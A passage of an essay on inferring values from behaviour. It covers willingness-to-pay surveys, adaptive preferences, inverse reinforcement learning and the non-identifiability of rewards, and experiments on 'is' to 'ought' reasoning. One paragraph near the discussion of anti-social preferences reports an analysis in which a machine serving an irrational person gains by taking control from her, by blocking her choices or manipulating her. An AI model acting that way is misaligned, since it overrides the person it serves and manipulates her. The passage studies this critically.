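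After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues asked Americans about a programme to prevent another such spill. The median household was willing to pay 31 dollars, which came to about 2.8 billion dollars for the whole country.

Many surveys ask for a vote instead of an amount. Each respondent hears one price and says whether she would vote for the programme if it added that much to her taxes. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) explain that economists regard this format as incentive compatible, meaning that it gives people no reason to misreport, if payment would be compulsory and respondents believe the survey could affect the decision. Someone who values the programme at more than the price then does best to vote yes. The drawback is that each answer tells us so little. Imagine that 70 per cent say yes at 10 dollars, 50 per cent at 30 dollars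 and 20 per cent at 60 dollars. A cautious estimate treats everyone as willing to pay only the highest price that the figures support:

0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 23 dollars

People often say they would pay for something and then don't. Economists call the gap between hypothetical and real payments hypothetical bias. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a meta-analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, puts stated payments at about twice real ones. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), found a lower median ratio of 1.35 in 28 studies, though a few very large ratios pulled the average up. Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an average overstatement of about 21 per cent for goods people buy in shops. People probably predict their own spending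 better when they have bought something similar before.

Researchers have tried several ways to close the gap. One is "cheap talk", a script that warns respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, reviewed 131 studies and found that cheap talk helped, as did asking respondents how certain they were of their answers. A later review by Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, *Mitigating Hypothetical Bias in Choice Experiments* (2025), is less encouraging about cheap talk. It looked closely at twelve studies that had tested such a script and published its wording. Three found that it worked, and four had mixed results. Researchers might also use respondents' certainty to correct their answers, for example by counting a yes as a no unless the respondent is at least fairly sure. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating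 Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found that such corrections can remove the bias completely, or even overshoot.

A correction that gets the average right can still be wrong about each person. If two people say they would pay 40 dollars, but one would actually pay 40 and the other nothing, halving both answers gives the right total but the wrong amount for each person. Real payments may not be the true measure either. When a charity asks for money to clean a beach, someone who cares a great deal may give nothing because she expects others to pay. Her survey answer might be closer than her donation to what the beach is worth to her.

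It is also unclear what the answers mean. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was 80 dollars for saving 2,000 birds, 78 dollars for 20,000 and 88 dollars for 200,000. The respondents can hardly have been reporting a price per bird. They may have been stating what they considered a decent contribution to a good cause. If so, Sen's distinction between commitment and welfare applies to surveys as well as to purchases.

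These are all problems of identification, but using the figures to decide policy also raises a problem of justification. If a landowner would pay 500 dollars to move a road away from his house, and 40 villagers would each pay 10 dollars to keep it away from theirs, the landowner's figure exceeds the villagers' total by 100 dollars. But the villagers may care more and have less money. Anyone who adds up willingness to pay assumes that each dollar counts the same, however rich or poor the person who would pay it.

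### Wanting less because one can have less

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster raised a different problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, he loses nothing by going without them. Elster called preferences like the fox's adaptive, because they adjust to what is possible without the person noticing or intending it. He distinguished them from preferences that people form by learning. Someone who has lived in both town and country and learned that she prefers the town will still prefer it if she has to move back to the country, whereas an adaptive preference would change with the move.

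The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum described real cases in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One was Jayamma, a labourer in the Indian state of Kerala who carried bricks on her head at a kiln for decades. Her employers promoted men to better-paid work, but never women. Jayamma didn't complain or spend time wishing for change, because she saw this as the way things were.

Here we may have no trouble with the identification step. Jayamma may be well informed, consistent and sincere, and give the same answer to every survey. But we doubt whether her contentment justifies the kiln's rule, and a better way of measuring her preferences would not settle that. Nussbaum answers with a list of things that every person ought to be able to do and be, such as to live in good health and to seek work on an equal basis with others. The list is openly normative, and she defends it by argument rather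 than by counting preferences.

Outsiders can be too quick, however, to conclude that people have adapted their preferences to their circumstances. The philosopher Uma Narayan objected in 2002 that many women who veil or defer to their husbands know exactly what they dislike about the arrangement, and accept it because the alternatives are worse. Calling their preferences adaptive misidentifies them, and is rather insulting. An observer who sees only compliance can't tell whether a woman has stopped wanting something or has decided not to ask for it.

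Adapting to a constraint doesn't always discredit a preference. A climber who loses his legs may come to love chess, though he might go back to the mountains if he could. His love of chess looks adaptive by Elster's test, but it would be absurd to tell him that it doesn't count. He and Jayamma both came to want what they could have, so the difference between them can't lie only in how their preferences came about. Part of the difference is that her employers were treating her unfairly, and we need a moral premise to say so.

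## Machines that infer goals from behaviour, since 2000

Computer scientists have a practical reason to infer people's goals from their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise its reward, so someone must first write a reward function, which scores outcomes or actions numerically. This is easy for chess, where a win can score 1 and a loss 0, but it is hard to list everything that matters in driving a car well.

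In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed inferring, from an expert's behaviour, a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their two motives, which were to model how humans and animals learn and to build agents that behave successfully in a particular domain. A reward function is also more useful than a record of actions when circumstances change. If a corridor is closed, a robot that has inferred that a nurse's goal is to reach the ward can look for another way there, whereas one that has only memorised her route cannot.

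The method resembles Samuelson's revealed preference and has a similar difficulty. A person's policy is a full specification of what she does in each situation. Ng and Russell assumed that the expert's policy was optimal, meaning that no other policy would collect more reward. But a reward function that gives every outcome zero makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Many more plausible functions fit too. Ng and Russell suggested choosing one that makes the expert's policy score as far above worse policies as possible. This gives a definite answer, but nothing in the expert's behaviour shows that it is the right one.

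### Cake or salad?

People also don't always choose what they like best. Suppose that someone eats at the same café every day and orders cake 73 per cent of the time and salad otherwise. An optimal chooser who liked cake better would never order the salad. Much later work therefore uses a noisy-choice model, in which the chance of an action rises with the exponential of β times its reward. For a single lunch:

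P(cake) = exp(β × reward of cake) ÷ [exp(β × reward of cake) + exp(β × reward of salad)]

The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the better option. In a task with many steps, the model uses the total reward she could expect after taking an action instead of the action's immediate reward.

Let D be the reward of cake minus the reward of salad. Dividing the chance of cake by the chance of salad gives exp(β × D). Since 0.73 ÷ 0.27 is about 2.7, which is roughly exp(1), β × D is about 1. Her lunches reveal this product but not the two numbers in it:

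| β | D | What she is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | She likes cake better by 1 and often picks the other thing |
| 10 | 0.1 | She likes cake better by only 0.1 but notices small differences |
| −1 | −1 | She likes salad better by 1 and tends to pick what she likes less |

All three descriptions predict cake 73 per cent of the time, so a thousand more lunches won't help us choose between them.

The difference between the first two rows is often harmless. If she also picks cake over fruit 88 per cent of the time, β times the difference in value between cake and fruit is about 2. She then prefers cake to fruit by twice as much as she prefers it to salad, whether β is 1 or 10. The third row is more serious because it reverses her preferences. It describes someone like a smoker who wants to stop and still buys cigarettes most mornings.

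### If the model is right

Even if we knew that the noisy-choice model was correct and that β was 1, we could work out only that cake is worth 1 more to her than salad, not what either is worth. The rewards might be 1 and 0, or −99 and −100. So someone who loves everything on the menu may order the same way as someone who hates all of it.

Tasks with several steps allow more ways to change the rewards without changing which plans are best. If we add 5 points whenever a person enters the kitchen and subtract 5 when she leaves it or the day ends, each visit adds nothing overall, so the best plans stay the same. In general, if Φ gives each state a number and γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay, we can add γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward of every step without affecting which plans are best. Researchers call this potential shaping.

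*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the reward functions that fit a noisy policy. For any choice of values for each state at each time, exactly one reward function fits both the policy and those values. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity comes from the model, so a better estimation method can't remove it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to far more general sets of states and actions, where behaviour also does not determine the rewards of events with zero probability.

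Researchers can narrow the set of possible reward functions by assuming that the true one has a simple structure, or by watching the same person in several environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in where actions lead, the inferred rewards will transfer to a new environment even though we haven't fully identified them.

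In a game, a player's choices depend on what she expects the others to do. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) therefore looks for a reward function that leads her to make roughly the same best responses as her true one, even if the two functions differ. This can still be impossible when the only evidence is one fixed pair of policies.

These results show what we can learn about rewards when we already know how people choose, which for the woman in the café means knowing β.

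### If the model is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in a model of human choice are harmless, since every standard model is wrong. Most methods assume that people choose optimally, choose with some noise, or follow a related model that adds a bonus for varying their actions. People are more complicated than any of these models, and Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever write a perfectly accurate one, except perhaps in narrow domains.

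Skalse and Abate's answer depends on what we want to recover. Suppose we want to know how someone would rank all possible policies. They prove that two reward functions give the same ranking exactly when we can turn one into the other by some combination of potential shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and shifting reward among the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. A model is then robust to an error if the reward function we infer with it still gives the true ranking.

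They also prove a lemma that makes such errors easier to check. In simplified form, a model is robust to an error when the person behaves just as the model predicts for *some* reward function with the right ranking. Suppose the model sets β at 1 but the woman's real β is 10. She behaves like someone with a β of 1 and rewards ten times as large. Multiplying by ten doesn't change the ranking, so the error is harmless. If her real β is −1, she behaves like someone whose rewards have the opposite sign, and the model infers the reverse of her preferences.

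A wrong assumption about β can do harm even when the program ranks each pair of options correctly. Suppose she chooses lunch carefully, with a β of 4, and films carelessly, with a β of 1. The better lunch is worth 0.5 more to her than the other, and the better film is worth 1 more. She picks the better lunch 88 per cent of the time and the better film 73 per cent. A program that assumes the same β for both will infer that the choice of lunch matters twice as much to her as the choice of film, when it matters half as much. If the program can arrange only one of them, it will arrange the better lunch, although she would gain more from the better film.

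In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can be led to express their preferences in the way a model assumes, rather than changing the model to fit people. This could make inferences from people's answers more reliable, provided the training changes only how they answer and not what they want.

### Any values fit any behaviour

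Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that we know how a person chooses. They describe her by three things:

- a policy, which specifies what she does in every situation;
- a reward function, which scores every action in every situation between −1 and 1;
- a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and so includes all her rationality, biases and mistakes.

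They suppose that the observer already knows her whole policy, so it can predict everything she would do and has nothing more to learn by watching. The observer must then split the policy into a planner and a reward function. The two are compatible with the policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces it.

The first part of their Theorem 1 states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

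To see what this allows, suppose that a woman always orders cake on Fridays and salad on other days. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs that fit any such policy:

- The planner ignores rewards and follows the pattern, and every reward is 0. She wants nothing.
- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else. She always gets exactly what she wants.
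- The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else. She always does what she wants least.

A machine that tries to serve her without knowing her reward function could do badly. Its regret is the reward it could have obtained for her minus the reward it did obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues from 2017 that whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as regret can ever be. A short argument shows why:

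1. Take a reward function R that allows the largest possible regret. Let B be the total reward from the best policy under R and W the total from the worst, so that the largest regret is B − W.
2. If the machine's policy earns M, its regret under R is B − M.
3. Now suppose that her true reward function is R with every sign reversed. The best policy now earns −W and the machine earns −M, so its regret is M − W.
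4. The two regrets add up to B − W, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

If cake is worth 1 and salad −1, or the reverse, a machine that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1, half the maximum of 2. A machine that always serves cake has a regret of 2 if salad is the better choice. The theorem concerns the worst case, not how likely that case is. NIPS (2018), a machine-learning conference, accepted the paper and published the referees' reports on it. One referee found little new in this part and thought the argument about simplicity was the main contribution.

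### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. The obvious reply to Theorem 1 is that "she wants nothing and orders cake on Fridays anyway" is a contrived theory. Armstrong and Mindermann answer by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument runs:

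1. Take the simplest compatible pair. A program that outputs it needs only a few more instructions to output the policy, because it just has to apply the planner to the reward function.
2. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs.
3. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
4. A few instructions also turn any compatible pair into its opposite, by reversing both the rewards and the way the planner responds to them.
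5. So simplicity barely distinguishes a mother who wants her children to flourish, and mostly chooses sensible means, from one who wants them to suffer and mostly chooses the wrong means.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs of the third and fifth lines assume that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that the extra instructions are short in it. Someone could design a language in which "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair has an enormously long description. Which languages count as reasonable is an open problem, though it is hard to believe that the answer would exclude ordinary languages, in which a short loop can pick the highest-scoring action.

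They conjecture, but don't prove, that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give three reasons. First, a realistic planner has to contain many numerical details about biases. For instance, people who have just looked at the last digits of their social security number will pay more for goods if the digits are high, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple theory of rationality without finding one.

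These arguments show that the true pair is complicated, but a person's whole policy is complicated too. The shortest program for her behaviour might well represent what she wants and how she pursues it, and the true pair would then be about as simple as any. A "slightly" more complex pair can also be much less likely. On a common way of favouring simple theories, each extra bit of length halves a theory's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. The NIPS referee complained that the constant in the submitted version's proofs might be large.

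This objection is stronger against the degenerate pairs than against the reversed one. Which of the two mothers takes a few bits less to describe could depend on the programming language, and it would be odd if that choice settled whether a woman loves her children. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising slow programs, and sketch a proof that this wouldn't help either.

A machine that infers rewards from behaviour then pursues them, so it matters which of two equally accurate theories it adopts. In physics, two theories that predict exactly the same events can often coexist harmlessly.

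### Charity

Philosophers had faced a similar problem. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson imagined someone trying to understand a foreigner's speech without a dictionary. She needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what his sentences mean, and vice versa. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was for her to assume that she would agree with most of what he believes.

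In his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to find out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis thought the answer should, as far as possible, make Karl's actions reasonable given his beliefs and desires. It should also attribute to him the beliefs and desires he ought to have, or those we would have in his place.

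These requirements exclude the degenerate pairs. If Karl wanted nothing, he would have no reason to order cake on Fridays. Lewis also holds that the requirements are part of what we mean by "belief" and "desire", so a theory that badly violates them isn't a serious rival account of what Karl wants.

This reply identifies the kind of assumption that is missing, but it doesn't show that we can do without one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about one another's motives must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Charity also gives little guidance about real mistakes. If we choose the interpretation that makes the smoker's purchases most reasonable, we will conclude that she wants to smoke. If we credit her with the desires we would have in her place, we may just be attributing our own values to her, which was Narayan's complaint about outsiders who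 judge women who veil.

### Reports, brains and a few assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his betting that he has the tens. Her call fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand. Other evidence might help show which goal she has.

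If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half, while another might estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below a half. The code would show us what she wants only if parts with names like "estimate from cards" really do what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain have no such labels. We could also watch Alice on a night when she knows Bob's cards, but then we have to assume that she wants the same thing on both nights.

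An observer that makes no assumptions about how a person chooses can't learn what she wants just by asking her, because it also has no assumptions about why she speaks. Her saying "I want the money" is one more piece of behaviour to predict. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for an algorithm to start using novels and psychology papers as information about what people want. In its pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are so tangled together in the brain that a few examples don't separate them, and the algorithm makes bad mistakes wherever we haven't provided labels.

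Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, can now discuss biases and desires much as people do. This gives some support to the optimistic scenario. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the models learned from people who already shared the assumptions.

Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same preferences underlie both, any differences must come from bias. This could reduce the assumptions we need, but we would still have to decide which of the two is biased, as we do with the smoker's words and her purchases.

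Researchers have also had some success with assumptions about particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work in which Owain Evans and colleagues infer preferences together with specific errors, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Suppose the smoker takes a longer road to work to avoid the tobacconist, but buys cigarettes whenever she has to pass the shop. Neither simply wanting cigarettes nor simply not wanting them would explain both choices. A person who wants to stop but gives too much weight to immediate pleasure would do both. So would a person who is happy to smoke but takes the longer road because her family has made her feel guilty. We can test that second explanation, for instance by seeing which road she takes when her family is away, so a modest set of assumptions may be enough in many cases.

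### Is this Hume's problem?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the is-ought problem. They treat behaviour as what is and the reward function as what ought to be, and conclude that nobody can infer the reward function from behaviour without extra assumptions.

But what a person values is a fact about her. "She likes cake better than salad" is a descriptive statement, just as "most people think lying is wrong" is. The theorem shows that facts about what she does don't determine facts about what she wants. Similar gaps exist between facts that have nothing to do with morality. For example, a rectangle with an area of 12 may be 3 by 4 or 2 by 6. Woods and Maguire noticed that some proofs of Hume's law would work equally well with octopuses in place of norms. Similarly, the proof of Theorem 1 would work for any two hidden causes of one visible effect.

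We can also test their claim by adding a bridge premise, such as "one ought to give people what they want", to the record of the woman's lunches. We still can't tell whether she wants cake, because we lack a premise about how she chooses, which seems to be a matter of psychology.

Their reading has some merit, however. To separate what a person wants from her mistakes, we need to know what counts as a mistake, and a mistake is a choice she ought not to have made, given her aims. Lewis's principle of charity contains an "ought" for the same reason, and so does an economist's decision to treat a smoker's craving as a malfunction.

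Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He argues that when we say someone has a certain preference, we are adopting an interpretation for a purpose, not stating a fact about the world. Daniel Dennett had described an "intentional stance", in which we treat something as a rational agent to predict what it will do. Armstrong wants to decide which preferences to satisfy, and he thinks the best interpretation for that may not be the best one for prediction. If he is right, choosing an interpretation is partly a decision about how to treat someone.

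A commenter replied that he really does prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denied it would be factually wrong. He compared preferences to temperature. Some things are hotter than others whatever scale we use, even one that gives hotter things lower numbers. He is surely right about agony, but Armstrong's view is more plausible for cases like that of the shopper who pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number. There may be no fact about what the chocolate is "really" worth to her.

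The theorem is therefore about the identification step. Some of the assumptions that would complete this step may be normative, but they are judgements about what it is reasonable for a person to do given her aims, not about whether anyone else should promote those aims. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that even a machine that knew people's preferences shouldn't treat them as the basis of what is right, and it lists anti-social preferences among the difficulties. The manager who values humiliating his staff has such a preference. We would not want a machine to help him act on it, even if the machine had identified his reward function perfectly and knew exactly how to help.

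The same question arises when the preferences are harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann point out in an appendix that if someone is not fully rational, a machine that maximises her true reward function will gain by taking control away from her. Suppose the machine has correctly inferred that she prefers salad but orders cake anyway. It could tell her so, stop the café from serving her cake, or manipulate her so that she never thinks of ordering it. The last two might well get her more of what she wants, but the reward function it inferred from her lunches doesn't show that it has a right to do either.

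## Experiments on how people mix the common with the right, since 2009

A researcher can ask people what ought to be done rather than infer their values from what they do. In the railway carriage, 92 of the 100 regular passengers keep silent and 61 think people ought to. Some of the 61 may favour silence only because almost everyone else there keeps silent, so their answers may not be separate evidence. In 2009 Bicchieri and Xiao showed that people dividing money were guided by what others had done. Psychologists have also studied whether learning what others do changes people's opinions about what is right.

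### Does a common act seem more moral?

In 2015 Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas used an implicit association test, which uses the speed at which people sort words to estimate how closely they link two ideas. Their participants strongly associated "common" with "moral". In further experiments, participants inferred that people approve of what is common and that what people approve of is common. They also tended to confuse what was common with what was approved of in recall tasks. Information about how common a behaviour was affected their own moral judgements.

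Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, proposed that people use the rule of thumb that common behaviour is moral. In nine experiments, how common a behaviour was consistently affected how moral people judged it to be. They judged both generous and selfish acts more moral when they were common than when they were rare. When Karolinska Institutet (2017) announced the results, Björn Lindström suggested that they could explain why moral attitudes change over time. They might also explain why people who grow up with a bad custom find it hard to criticise.

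In six studies with 2,671 participants, reported in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people for their views of a behaviour, told them that either 20 or 80 per cent of people did it, and then asked again. Participants who read "80 per cent" rated the behaviour as more moral than before, and those who read "20 per cent" rated it as less moral, but the higher figure had the larger effect.

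Participants answered the same questions before and after reading the figure, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. But such guessing is a weaker explanation for why they responded more to some figures than to others. They changed their views more about fairness and conventions than about harm and personal preferences. They also changed their estimates of what other people consider moral more than their own moral judgements.

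This pattern is fairly sensible. If 80 per cent of people do something, that is some evidence that they approve of it. How common an act is may also affect what people ought to do when they need to coordinate, as when driving. But it seems much less relevant to whether an act that hurts someone is wrong.

In two of their studies on health behaviours, Goldring and Heiphetz (2020) found that participants judged a behaviour more moral the more common it was in their own racial group. Its frequency in another racial group had a significantly weaker effect. If participants had only been using other people's habits to learn what is healthy, we would expect both groups' habits to count about equally.

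### Hibbles and Glerks

Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho studied the same inference in children, using two invented groups called Hibbles and Glerks. Each group had its own harmless habits, such as eating one kind of berry or playing with one kind of toy. They then described an individual who followed either his own group's habits or the other group's, and asked participants to judge him.

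The University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* describes a study that compared children aged 4 to 6, 7 to 9 and 10 to 13 with adults. Children disapproved when a member of one group, the Hibbles, played with the toys of another group, the Glerks. Older children disapproved less, and adults didn't share the children's view. The children disapproved whether the groups were competing or cooperating. An individual's departure from his own past habits didn't have the same effect, so the children were responding to what the group did.

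These children can't simply have thought that the other group's berries were poisonous, since the Glerks ate them. They may have thought that members owe their group some loyalty, but that probably doesn't explain the whole effect. In *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development*, a study of 747 children and adults, children aged 4 to 9 also said it was wrong for an animal to behave in a way that was unusual for its kind, even though an animal that eats unusual food isn't being disloyal to anyone.

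The adults' tolerance of the unusual Hibble can perhaps be reconciled with the results of the other experiments, because those mostly measured small changes in ratings, often of real behaviour. An adult may refuse to call a harmless choice of toy wrong and still think slightly better of a practice after learning that it is widespread.

### Why roses on Valentine's Day?

Tworek and Cimpian (2016) tried to explain why people move so easily from "is" to "ought". When asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, most of us first think that roses are beautiful and smell sweet. Tworek and Cimpian call this an inherent explanation because it appeals to features of the things themselves. They think the main reason was that sellers needed a flower they could import in bulk in February. People who overlook this commercial history may feel that the flowers had to be roses, and therefore that one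 ought to give roses.

They tested this in five studies:

| Participants | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 122 adults | Liking for inherent explanations, and views on whether habits such as eating pizza or driving to work are good | Correlation of 0.30 |
| 112 adults | The same link for typical behaviour (giving roses) and atypical behaviour (giving sweaters) | A positive link for typical behaviour only |
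| 80 children aged 4 to 7 | The same link for facts such as money being green | Correlation of 0.45 |
| 267 adults | A group that first read historical or commercial explanations, and a control group | Average approval of 5.45 against 5.78 on a nine-point scale |
| 48 children aged 4 to 7 | Facts with a historical explanation, and facts with an inherent one | Average approval of 0.66 against 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

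The second study is evidence that the correlation in the first did not come merely from people who agree with every "should". Such people would also approve of giving sweaters, but a liking for inherent explanations did not predict that approval. The link was small. On a scale from 0 to 100, people one standard deviation above the average in their liking for inherent explanations rated typical behaviour about 5 points higher than people one standard deviation below it.

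Replications have given mixed results. Tworek and Cimpian repeated their second study with 168 people, after publicly registering their plan, and found the same pattern. The pattern did not appear in another study, in which typical and atypical behaviours differed less in how common they were. A later attempt to repeat the first study, with 74 people, found a correlation of only 0.18, which could easily be due to chance. This failure is weak evidence against the finding, because a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.30 about one time in four.

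The last two studies are the best evidence that explanations affect judgements, because the researchers changed the explanations. But explanations can't be the only reason people approve of common habits, since those who read that people give flowers because of florists' advertising still approved of such habits nearly as much as the control group did. Learning that advertisers promoted a habit may also make a reader think worse of it, whatever she believes about roses.

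It is also unclear how much of a mistake these people made. If we give roses because they are beautiful, anyone who wants to give something beautiful has a reason to choose them, but the explanation that importers could get them in February provides no such reason. Someone who believes we give roses for their beauty may have the history wrong, but she relies on a reasonable premise about presents when she concludes that "one ought to give roses".

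In *How “is” shapes “ought” for folk-biological concepts*, Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo (2022) examine why people who know that most zebras have stripes tend to think that zebras *should* have them. They suggest that people assume a common feature has a function, and infer from the function how the animal ought to be. A zebra without stripes then seems defective. This could also apply to customs, if people assume that a widespread custom must be useful.

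### What counts as normal?

A survey might ask whether it is normal to talk in the carriage. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2017), found that "normal" means neither "usual" nor "ideal" but something of both. They asked 92 people about twenty amounts, such as hours of television a day. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount and a third gave a normal amount. Here are five of the results:

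| | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Servings of vegetables a month | 34.81 | 67.67 | 51.97 |
| Books read a year | 10.07 | 26.15 | 9.90 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |

People thought the average person watches an abnormal amount of television and tells an abnormal number of lies. In 14 of the 20 cases, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal. The last two rows are among the six exceptions. When Bear and Knobe repeated the study with a larger sample, three of the six were exceptions again, so the normal amount can't always be a compromise between the average and the ideal.

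The researchers invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar", to test whether ideals cause the shift. They showed 302 people pictures of 100 stagnars of different lengths, each for one second and with a grade from A to F for how good it was for hunting. Some people saw mostly short stagnars and others mostly long ones. The researchers chose the best length at random for each person. Afterwards, some participants adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar and others to show an average one.

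Participants judged the "normal" stagnar, an invented tool, to be longer when the stagnars they had seen were longer, and also when the best length was longer. Their estimates of the "average" stagnar did not move towards the best length, and even moved slightly away from it. So participants could remember what was usual when asked, and only their answers about what was normal shifted towards the ideal. Because the tool was invented, they could not have been repeating what they had heard others call normal.

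This experiment shows that ideals affect what people call normal, whereas the carriage survey raises the reverse worry, that habits affect what people call right. Bear and Knobe suggest that people may also learn what is good from what is normal, but they didn't test this. If they are right, people can slide from "is" to "ought" without noticing:

1. Most people watch four hours of television a day.
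2. So watching four hours a day is normal.
3. So there is nothing wrong with watching four hours a day.

The second line follows from the first only if "normal" means "usual", but it supports the third only if the word also means something like "all right". Moore's complaint about writers who thought that whatever is normal must be good applies here.

### When common practice is good evidence

People who infer "ought" from "is" are sometimes being sensible. A traveller who sees that nobody in a village eats the berries of a certain bush would be wise to avoid them too, because the villagers have had longer to find out what makes people ill.

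Suppose that eight villagers out of ten refuse the berries and the other two eat them. The traveller begins by thinking it equally likely that the berries are harmful or harmless. Each villager has formed his own opinion and has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Each refusal is then 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, times as likely if the berries are harmful, and each villager who eats them counts equally the other way. Two of the refusals cancel the two who eat, which leaves six:

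1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 11.4

The odds are now 11.4 to 1 that the berries are harmful, a probability of about 92 per cent. But suppose all eight who refuse are copying one cautious grandmother, while the two who eat the berries decided for themselves. The eight refusals then count as one opinion, and the odds of harm are 1.5 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5), or 2 to 3. The berries are now probably harmless, although the villagers' behaviour is the same. We have to know how people came to follow a common practice to judge how strong the evidence from it is.

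A similar argument applies to old institutions. In his dissent when the United States Supreme Court recognised same-sex marriage in 2015, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that societies all over the world had confined marriage to a man and a woman for millennia. Tworek and Cimpian observe that he might have been inferring "ought" from "is", or might have been appealing to an argument they trace to Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). On that argument, institutions that have lasted a long time have proved their value, because the many generations who lived with them would have noticed serious faults.

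The argument is strongest when the people who follow a practice also suffer if it goes wrong, as they do with poisonous berries. Slavery lasted for thousands of years because the people who suffered from it weren't the ones who decided whether to keep it. The survival of such a practice is very poor evidence that it was right, though it is good evidence that it suited the people who could have ended it.

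Even when a practice is a reliable guide, we learn from it only what works for some purpose. The traveller can infer from the villagers' habits that the berries are probably harmful, but not that she ought to stay well.

### Counting the silence twice

Common practice can therefore be evidence, but we shouldn't count it twice. Suppose 35 of the 61 passengers who favour silence do so because they know that nurses are sleeping after a night shift. The other 26 have only noticed that nobody talks and assume they shouldn't either. Citing both the 92 silent passengers and the 61 who favour silence as evidence would count the silence again in the opinions of the 26.

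In a noisier carriage, those 26 might have said in the same survey that talking was fine. Hart's account of a social rule requires both a shared habit and a shared attitude towards it. These two conditions may be linked in the same way, because a habit can help produce the attitude that turns it into a rule.

Survey answers about right and wrong can reasonably depend on how common a practice is. Dworkin's churchgoers would be right to change their answer about hats if the practice changed, but not their answer about lying. A researcher could ask passengers whether it would still be wrong to talk if most people in the carriage did. Some will predict their own opinions badly, so it would be better to survey similar carriages with different habits as well. If many passengers supported silence even where people usually talk, that would suggest they have a reason other than common practice.

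### Labels and language models

Many computer programs learn to classify pictures or text from examples that people have labelled. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that having people label the relevant facts, and then applying a rule to those labels, doesn't reproduce human judgements of whether something breaks the rule.

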